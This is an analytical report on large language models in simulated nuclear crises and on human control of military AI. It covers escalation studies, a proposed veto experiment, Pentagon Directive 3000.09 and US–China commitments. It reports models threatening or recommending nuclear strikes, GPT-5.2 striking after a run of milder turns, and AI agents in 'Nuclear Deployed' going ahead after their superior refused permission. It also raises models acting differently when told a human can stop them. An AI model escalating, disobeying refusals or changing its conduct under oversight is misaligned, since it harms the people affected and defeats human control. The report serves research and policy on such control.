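The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, did so least often, and GLM, another Chinese model, most often. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The country mattered more than the added sentences. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, while the sentences raised no model's rate by more than about eight percentage points. No experts answered the same questions, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

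GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and the number of decisions it made explains only part of the difference between its results. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn, independent of the others, would add up to about 28 per cent over a game, but GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in 64 per cent of its seats. Payne's crises could also get worse from one turn to the next, and his rules rewarded escalation.

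The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed in just 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent some were nuclear options and others were not. A government that tested a model once on each question could easily miss its most dangerous recommendation.

### Why do the models escalate?

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models themselves, because they behaved so differently in the same crisis. In a scenario about keeping allies, the game between Claude and Gemini reached nuclear threats against cities and ended within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that deadlines overcame this reluctance. Outsiders cannot check this explanation without details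 of the training, although the aggressive behaviour of GPT-4-Base is consistent with it.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the text that models learn from. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, but much less about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

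*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, offers some indirect support for this. It found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may have made them more cautious, but changing the language can also affect how well a model's safety training works. Training text explains the differences between models less convincingly, because they have probably learned from much of the same writing.

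League and Dawson suspect that the goals of a game affect how far its AI players escalate. The players in their simulated border crisis avoided war when they set their own aims, even in a second version that gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so the goals may not be the only reason the first two versions were calmer than his game.

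Other results show that the set-up of a simulation affects what models decide. Chupilkin changed how often the models went to war just by telling them when the game would end. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion.

Users can also reduce escalation without changing the model or the game. Elbaum and Panter ran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game ten times under each setting with Mistral-7B, a small model. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent. Nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten standard runs to none. The study did not measure whether the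 countries achieved their aims, so some that escalated less may have given in.

A lower temperature makes a model more predictable but not necessarily more peaceful. If its most likely choice is an attack, removing the randomness would make it attack more often. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the benchmark's escalation scenarios. It was the most likely to recommend no escalation, but also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons.

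These explanations are compatible, because the rules and goals determine how much a player gains by escalating, while a model's training affects how readily it escalates. If that is right, no model has a single escalation rate that a government could look up. Officials would have to test the model with the goals, instructions and time limits it would face in use.

Such tests reveal little about how human leaders would behave, as Panda and Reddie stress. They can also mislead researchers about the models themselves. In League and Dawson's AI-played Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. Running more games would have measured this tendency more precisely but would not have corrected it.

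### What a veto might catch

A supervisor could spot erratic recommendations by asking the model the same question again. In the benchmark, 78 per cent of the nuclear answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, were to questions that it also gave non-nuclear answers to. If a model recommended the same strike every time, repeating the question would not show whether the strike was a mistake, and the supervisor would need independent information about the crisis.

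GPT-5.2's late attack would have been hard to anticipate. After 18 turns in which the model did less than it threatened, a supervisor might have stopped watching closely. The model also described its strikes as "controlled" and limited to military targets, which could have made them sound moderate. But an order to use nuclear weapons is conspicuous, and a supervisor would probably question it more readily than another label on a radar screen.

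None of these studies compares the same model with and without a human who can stop it. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It had some AI agents ask a superior for permission, which the superior always refused, and some of them went ahead anyway. The refusal was a message that could not block the action, so the experiment tested whether agents obey, not the effect of a working veto.

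### A test with and without a veto

League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model and one scenario, varying whether the players choose from a menu and whether they receive a goal. Researchers could add a human supervisor to that design. They would need to separately vary whether the supervisor can stop the model and what the model is told about that ability.

| | Model told that a human can stop it | Model told that nobody can stop it |
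|---|---|---|
| A human can stop it | Known supervisor | Hidden supervisor |
| Nobody can stop it | Imaginary supervisor | No supervisor |

A model may act differently when it expects a human to catch its mistakes. In an invented example, a model orders a nuclear strike in 20 per cent of crises when told that nobody can intervene, and in 40 per cent when told that someone can. A supervisor who stopped 60 per cent of the orders in the second case would still let strikes go ahead in 16 per cent of crises, only a fifth fewer than with no supervisor.

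Actions would take effect unless the supervisor stopped them within a set time, such as 20 seconds in some games and two minutes in others. In half the games, the model would have the goal of winning the dispute, and in the rest it would set its own goal. The opponent would be the same model in every game and would not know whether the other side had a supervisor. Some reports of enemy attacks would be false and others true, so a supervisor who stopped everything would also do harm.

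The researchers would measure:

- how many crises led to deaths or nuclear use, and how soon
- how often the fighting stopped once it had begun, how long that took and whether either side made a concession
- how many mistaken attacks went ahead and how many justified ones the supervisor stopped
- what people playing the national leaders thought a mistake would cost, before and after the crisis

Suppose nuclear use occurs in 30 per cent of crises without a supervisor and 20 per cent with one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 290 crises in each setting, or about 1,160 across all four. People would supervise half of those. If each person supervised ten, the researchers would need 58 people, and probably more, because the same person tends to make similar decisions.

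The researchers could make better use of those people by saving each game just before the model's first order to attack, then continuing from that point several times with a supervisor and several times without one. This would show what the veto changed once the model had decided to attack. They would still need the full games to see whether the model behaved differently before that point when it had a supervisor.

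Developers may update a model during such a study. League and Dawson suggest running a copy on the researchers' own computers to avoid this, but that would rule out some of the most advanced models, which officials may be using.

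## Technical limits and agreements on human control

Engineers and commanders can do part of a supervisor's work in advance by restricting where, when and how often a weapon fires. Governments can also promise each other to keep people in control of their weapons, but a rival that cannot see a weapon's settings has to take much of that promise on trust.

### Limits set in advance

Preset limits keep working when the supervisor is distracted, too slow or out of contact. They are good at preventing attacks from repeating or spreading but much less effective at preventing a single wrong shot, and the enemy can exploit each of them.

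| Limit | Escalation it blocks | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded area | A weapon strays over a border or attacks a site linked to nuclear forces | Enemy forces can shelter outside the area |
| Time limit | A weapon keeps attacking after governments have agreed to stop | Weapons expire before they find a target |
| Cap on shots | One fault destroys many targets, or an exchange keeps growing | An enemy can send more missiles than the cap allows for |
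| Defensive targets only | An intercepted missile leads to attacks on launchers and bases | The enemy's launchers survive and can fire again |
| Delay before firing | An exchange outruns the people in charge | The side that waits may lose forces while it waits |
| Automatic cut-off when contact is lost | A weapon nobody can reach keeps fighting | An enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming its radio |

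How well an area limit works depends on what its planners know. In Laird's hypothetical campaign against Kaliningrad, NATO could forbid its swarms to attack any radar that also serves Russia's nuclear forces. This would give Moscow less reason to fear a disarming strike, but those radars would keep guiding missiles towards NATO aircraft. The swarms might also still attack radars whose double role NATO didn't know about.

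Caps work best against a fault that repeats. In the earlier example of ten faulty launchers that nobody could stop, a cap of two missiles per launcher would reduce the mistaken shots from 160 to 20. But if 12 real missiles approach a launcher that needs one interceptor for each, the cap lets ten through. Commanders can reduce this risk by requiring human approval for any shots beyond the cap, so that humans are out of the loop only for the first two.

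Restricting a weapon to defensive targets helps only if the system identifies those targets correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 believed they were defending themselves against a missile.

A delay does the least harm to the side that adopts it when it applies to counter-attacks but not to self-defence. Suppose a ship's interceptors fire at incoming missiles immediately, but its other weapons wait three minutes before attacking whatever launched them. In the earlier model, an exchange in which each response was 1.5 times as strong as the last grew to about five times its original strength before people halted it. If just one side adds the three-minute delay, the strength never exceeds 1.5 times the original, because the exchange escalates only if both sides keep replying. A government could therefore adopt this limit without waiting for its rival to agree,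 but the delay would give the enemy's launchers three minutes to move or fire again.

A time limit is less vulnerable to jamming than a cut-off, because the drone needs only a clock.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, borrows another limit from the handling of nuclear weapons. This limit, which Torges calls containment, restricts how much of a force any one point in the command network can reach. Suppose one controller directs 100 drones and has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong in a crisis. If ten controllers directed ten drones each, with the same chance of failure and no shared flaw, they would almost never all fail together, but the chance of at least one failing would be 9.6 per cent. Containment makes a catastrophe much rarer but a small incident much more common, so it is a poor choice in a crisis where one stray shot could start a war.

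Torges expects commanders to accept protections against hackers and faulty machines, because these preserve their control. He thinks commanders will often resist checks on their own orders, such as a rule requiring a second person to agree before the force attacks.

### What Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already includes some of these limits. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or get further operator input. The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and controls that show trained operators how to switch functions off.

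US Defense Department policy requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control. The policy does not require a human to approve each shot, or even to be able to stop it. A commander who studies an area and then launches a drone that picks its own targets could therefore satisfy the policy with humans out of the loop.

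Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping ambiguities from the 2012 version, including this phrase. The US government had defended the vagueness in a 2018 white paper, arguing that the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations.

The directive treats supervised weapons more leniently than unsupervised ones. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Supervised weapons can skip this review if they defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed drones and target equipment rather than people. A lethal weapon with humans out of the loop has no such exemption, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. A law passed for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver,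 according to the Congressional Research Service.

The directive defines supervision as operators being able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is less than a veto over every shot. A ship's defence system that fires before anyone can react might qualify if its crew could stop it soon afterwards. The directive does not specify how much damage is unacceptable, and in a standoff between nuclear powers, shooting down one airliner could be too much. Limiting targets to equipment also protects fewer lives than it may seem to, because a military aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside.

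The directive does not cover cyber operations, where machines could respond to each other fastest. It also does not cover systems that are not weapons, apparently including software that only advises commanders.

#### The revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest public one.

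The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It sets no deadline for that action, so reprogramming a weapon the day after a mistaken shot might qualify. The definition therefore does not distinguish humans on the loop from humans out of it either.

US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later to warn against a hurried rewrite that shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the directive to cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This would bring in much of the decision-support software that the directive now leaves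 out.

American military thinking may be moving the other way. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) repeated a Western news report on the Pentagon's revised doctrine for choosing targets. According to this account, humans initiate actions under current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible future shift to AI initiating them under human control. It adds that fast wars and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. Humans would then move from in the loop to on the loop, and eventually out of it. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet relaying another outlet's report, so its wording is uncertain evidence of what the doctrine says.

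### What governments have promised each other

| Step | Separates on the loop from out of the loop? | Covers conventional weapons? | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | No | No, only the use of nuclear weapons | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | It could carry messages about them | It includes no means of verification |
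| Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen, November 2026 | No | Yes, by one American official's account | No |
| UN decision in Geneva, November 2026 | Not yet, because nobody has agreed the text | Yes | Undecided |

#### The 2024 nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, and an American official had publicly invited China and Russia to join them, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

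The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), published before the Lima meeting, explains that China had hesitated because Washington had already made its promise without asking for anything in return. China therefore had little to gain by offering the same promise in a negotiation.

The statement does not define human control. It plainly conflicts with a machine that launches nuclear weapons with nobody able to stop it. It is less clear whether the statement forbids a machine that launches unless a president intervenes, or a system like the Soviet Perimeter, in which a few officers carried out the final steps. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough to manage the risks of AI in nuclear command.

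#### The incident channel

Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the incident channel of September 2026 came with a wider US–China dialogue on AI. A channel between governments is too slow to halt a two-minute exchange, but it could help in the hours afterwards, while leaders decide whether to retaliate.

A message about a preset limit may be more useful than one about a supervisor because the other side can test it. If a government says that its lost drones will stop attacking at 15:00, the other side can keep its ships away and watch what happens after that time. It cannot check a claim that an officer is watching the drones.

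#### The talks in Shenzhen

Officials' accounts of the November talks go further than the written record. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. If Bessent described it correctly, it covers far more than nuclear launch. But "involved" is a weak requirement, because a destroyer captain who switches the ship's defences to automatic in the morning would still be involved in a shot the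 system fires at noon.

#### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

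An earlier draft of the rules required a human to check the target before a strike, but negotiators removed that requirement, according to УНН's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September. Applied to every strike, the check would have kept a human in the loop, ruling out both AI that humans only supervise and AI that operates with humans out of the loop. Without it, the rules could permit both unless negotiators add a separate requirement that somebody be able to intervene.

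In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. Britain's policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases by itself specifies whether a person must be able to stop a shot. The talks work by consensus, which gives governments a reason to choose words that each can interpret differently.

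### What a rival could check

Even after a weapon has been used, outsiders may not be able to establish what part a human played, and a government in a crisis would have only hours to try. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using Turkish Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Just Security notes that some analysts took this to mean the drones were fully autonomous, while the manufacturer disputes that reading.

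Physical limits are easier to check than software. Inspectors could count the missiles on a launcher or measure a drone's fuel tank, and crews cannot change either by flipping a switch. Radar can show whether armed drones stay out of an agreed zone. An agreement based on these limits would guarantee less than a promise of human supervision, but each side would be more likely to notice if the other broke it.

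### Narrow or broad commitments

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's 2024 agreement "a valuable first step", which they had argued for earlier. Such a narrow promise is practical because it covers the decision with the worst consequences, the use of nuclear weapons, and governments can agree to it without first defining an autonomous weapon. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike also gives up little by leaving that decision to a person.

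In the same interview, Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear AI less priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. An agreement limited to nuclear launch therefore restrains little of what the American military is doing with AI.

One argument for broader commitments is that conventional incidents can escalate. A destroyer that shot down an airliner by mistake would not violate a commitment that covers only nuclear weapons, but the response might involve nuclear forces. The scope of such a commitment is also hard to define because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the line between conventional and nuclear command systems is blurred.

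A promise of human control that covers only the launch decision also leaves out the warning systems that inform it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. This might prevent a false alarm, but AI may lack the political and military context to judge whether a real launch is a threat. If it judged wrongly and a president acted on its assessment, the promise would still have been kept. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

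Broad commitments would be harder to negotiate because many countries rely on automatic missile defences. A workable agreement would probably have to exempt weapons that only intercept incoming missiles and focus mainly on those that attack ships, crewed aircraft and bases. Attacks on these targets are the most likely to provoke retaliation, and humans often have more time to decide on them than on intercepting a missile.

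### The objection that a slower side may lose

Military planners can reply that restraint is dangerous if the enemy does not share it. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans about "hyperwar", in which fighting moves too fast for human control. Torges warns that once an adversary automates, doing the same can become "a forced move". Russia may already have begun to automate. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia fielded an autonomous drone, the V2U, in February 2025, and Just Security writes that it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

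A simple model shows when this objection holds. Let E be the advantage a government gains by being faster than its rival, and K the expected harm from the extra accidents that follow if it removes its supervisors. The table gives the government's result.

| | Rival keeps supervisors | Rival removes supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep supervisors | 0 | −E |
| Remove supervisors | E − K | −K |

Removing supervisors changes a government's result by E − K, whatever the rival does. If E is 10 and K is 4, both governments remove them and end up at −4, instead of the 0 they would get by keeping them. An agreement to keep supervisors could help both, but it needs verification because each would gain 6 by cheating. If E is 3 and K is still 4, each government does better by keeping its supervisors even without an agreement. The table leaves out the harm from the rival's accidents, which would make the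 result even worse when both remove them.

E is probably large for a ship facing many incoming missiles, because a few seconds can decide whether the ship survives. It is much smaller for a drone strike that takes minutes to arrive, and for nuclear retaliation by submarines that can wait. This may be why governments found the nuclear promise relatively easy to make, and it suggests they could extend it to some conventional attacks without much military loss.

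Governments may also overestimate E, because rivals hide their software and, as Just Security notes, weapons companies describe their products in whatever terms will win contracts. A government could then remove its human supervisors to match a capability that its rival does not have.
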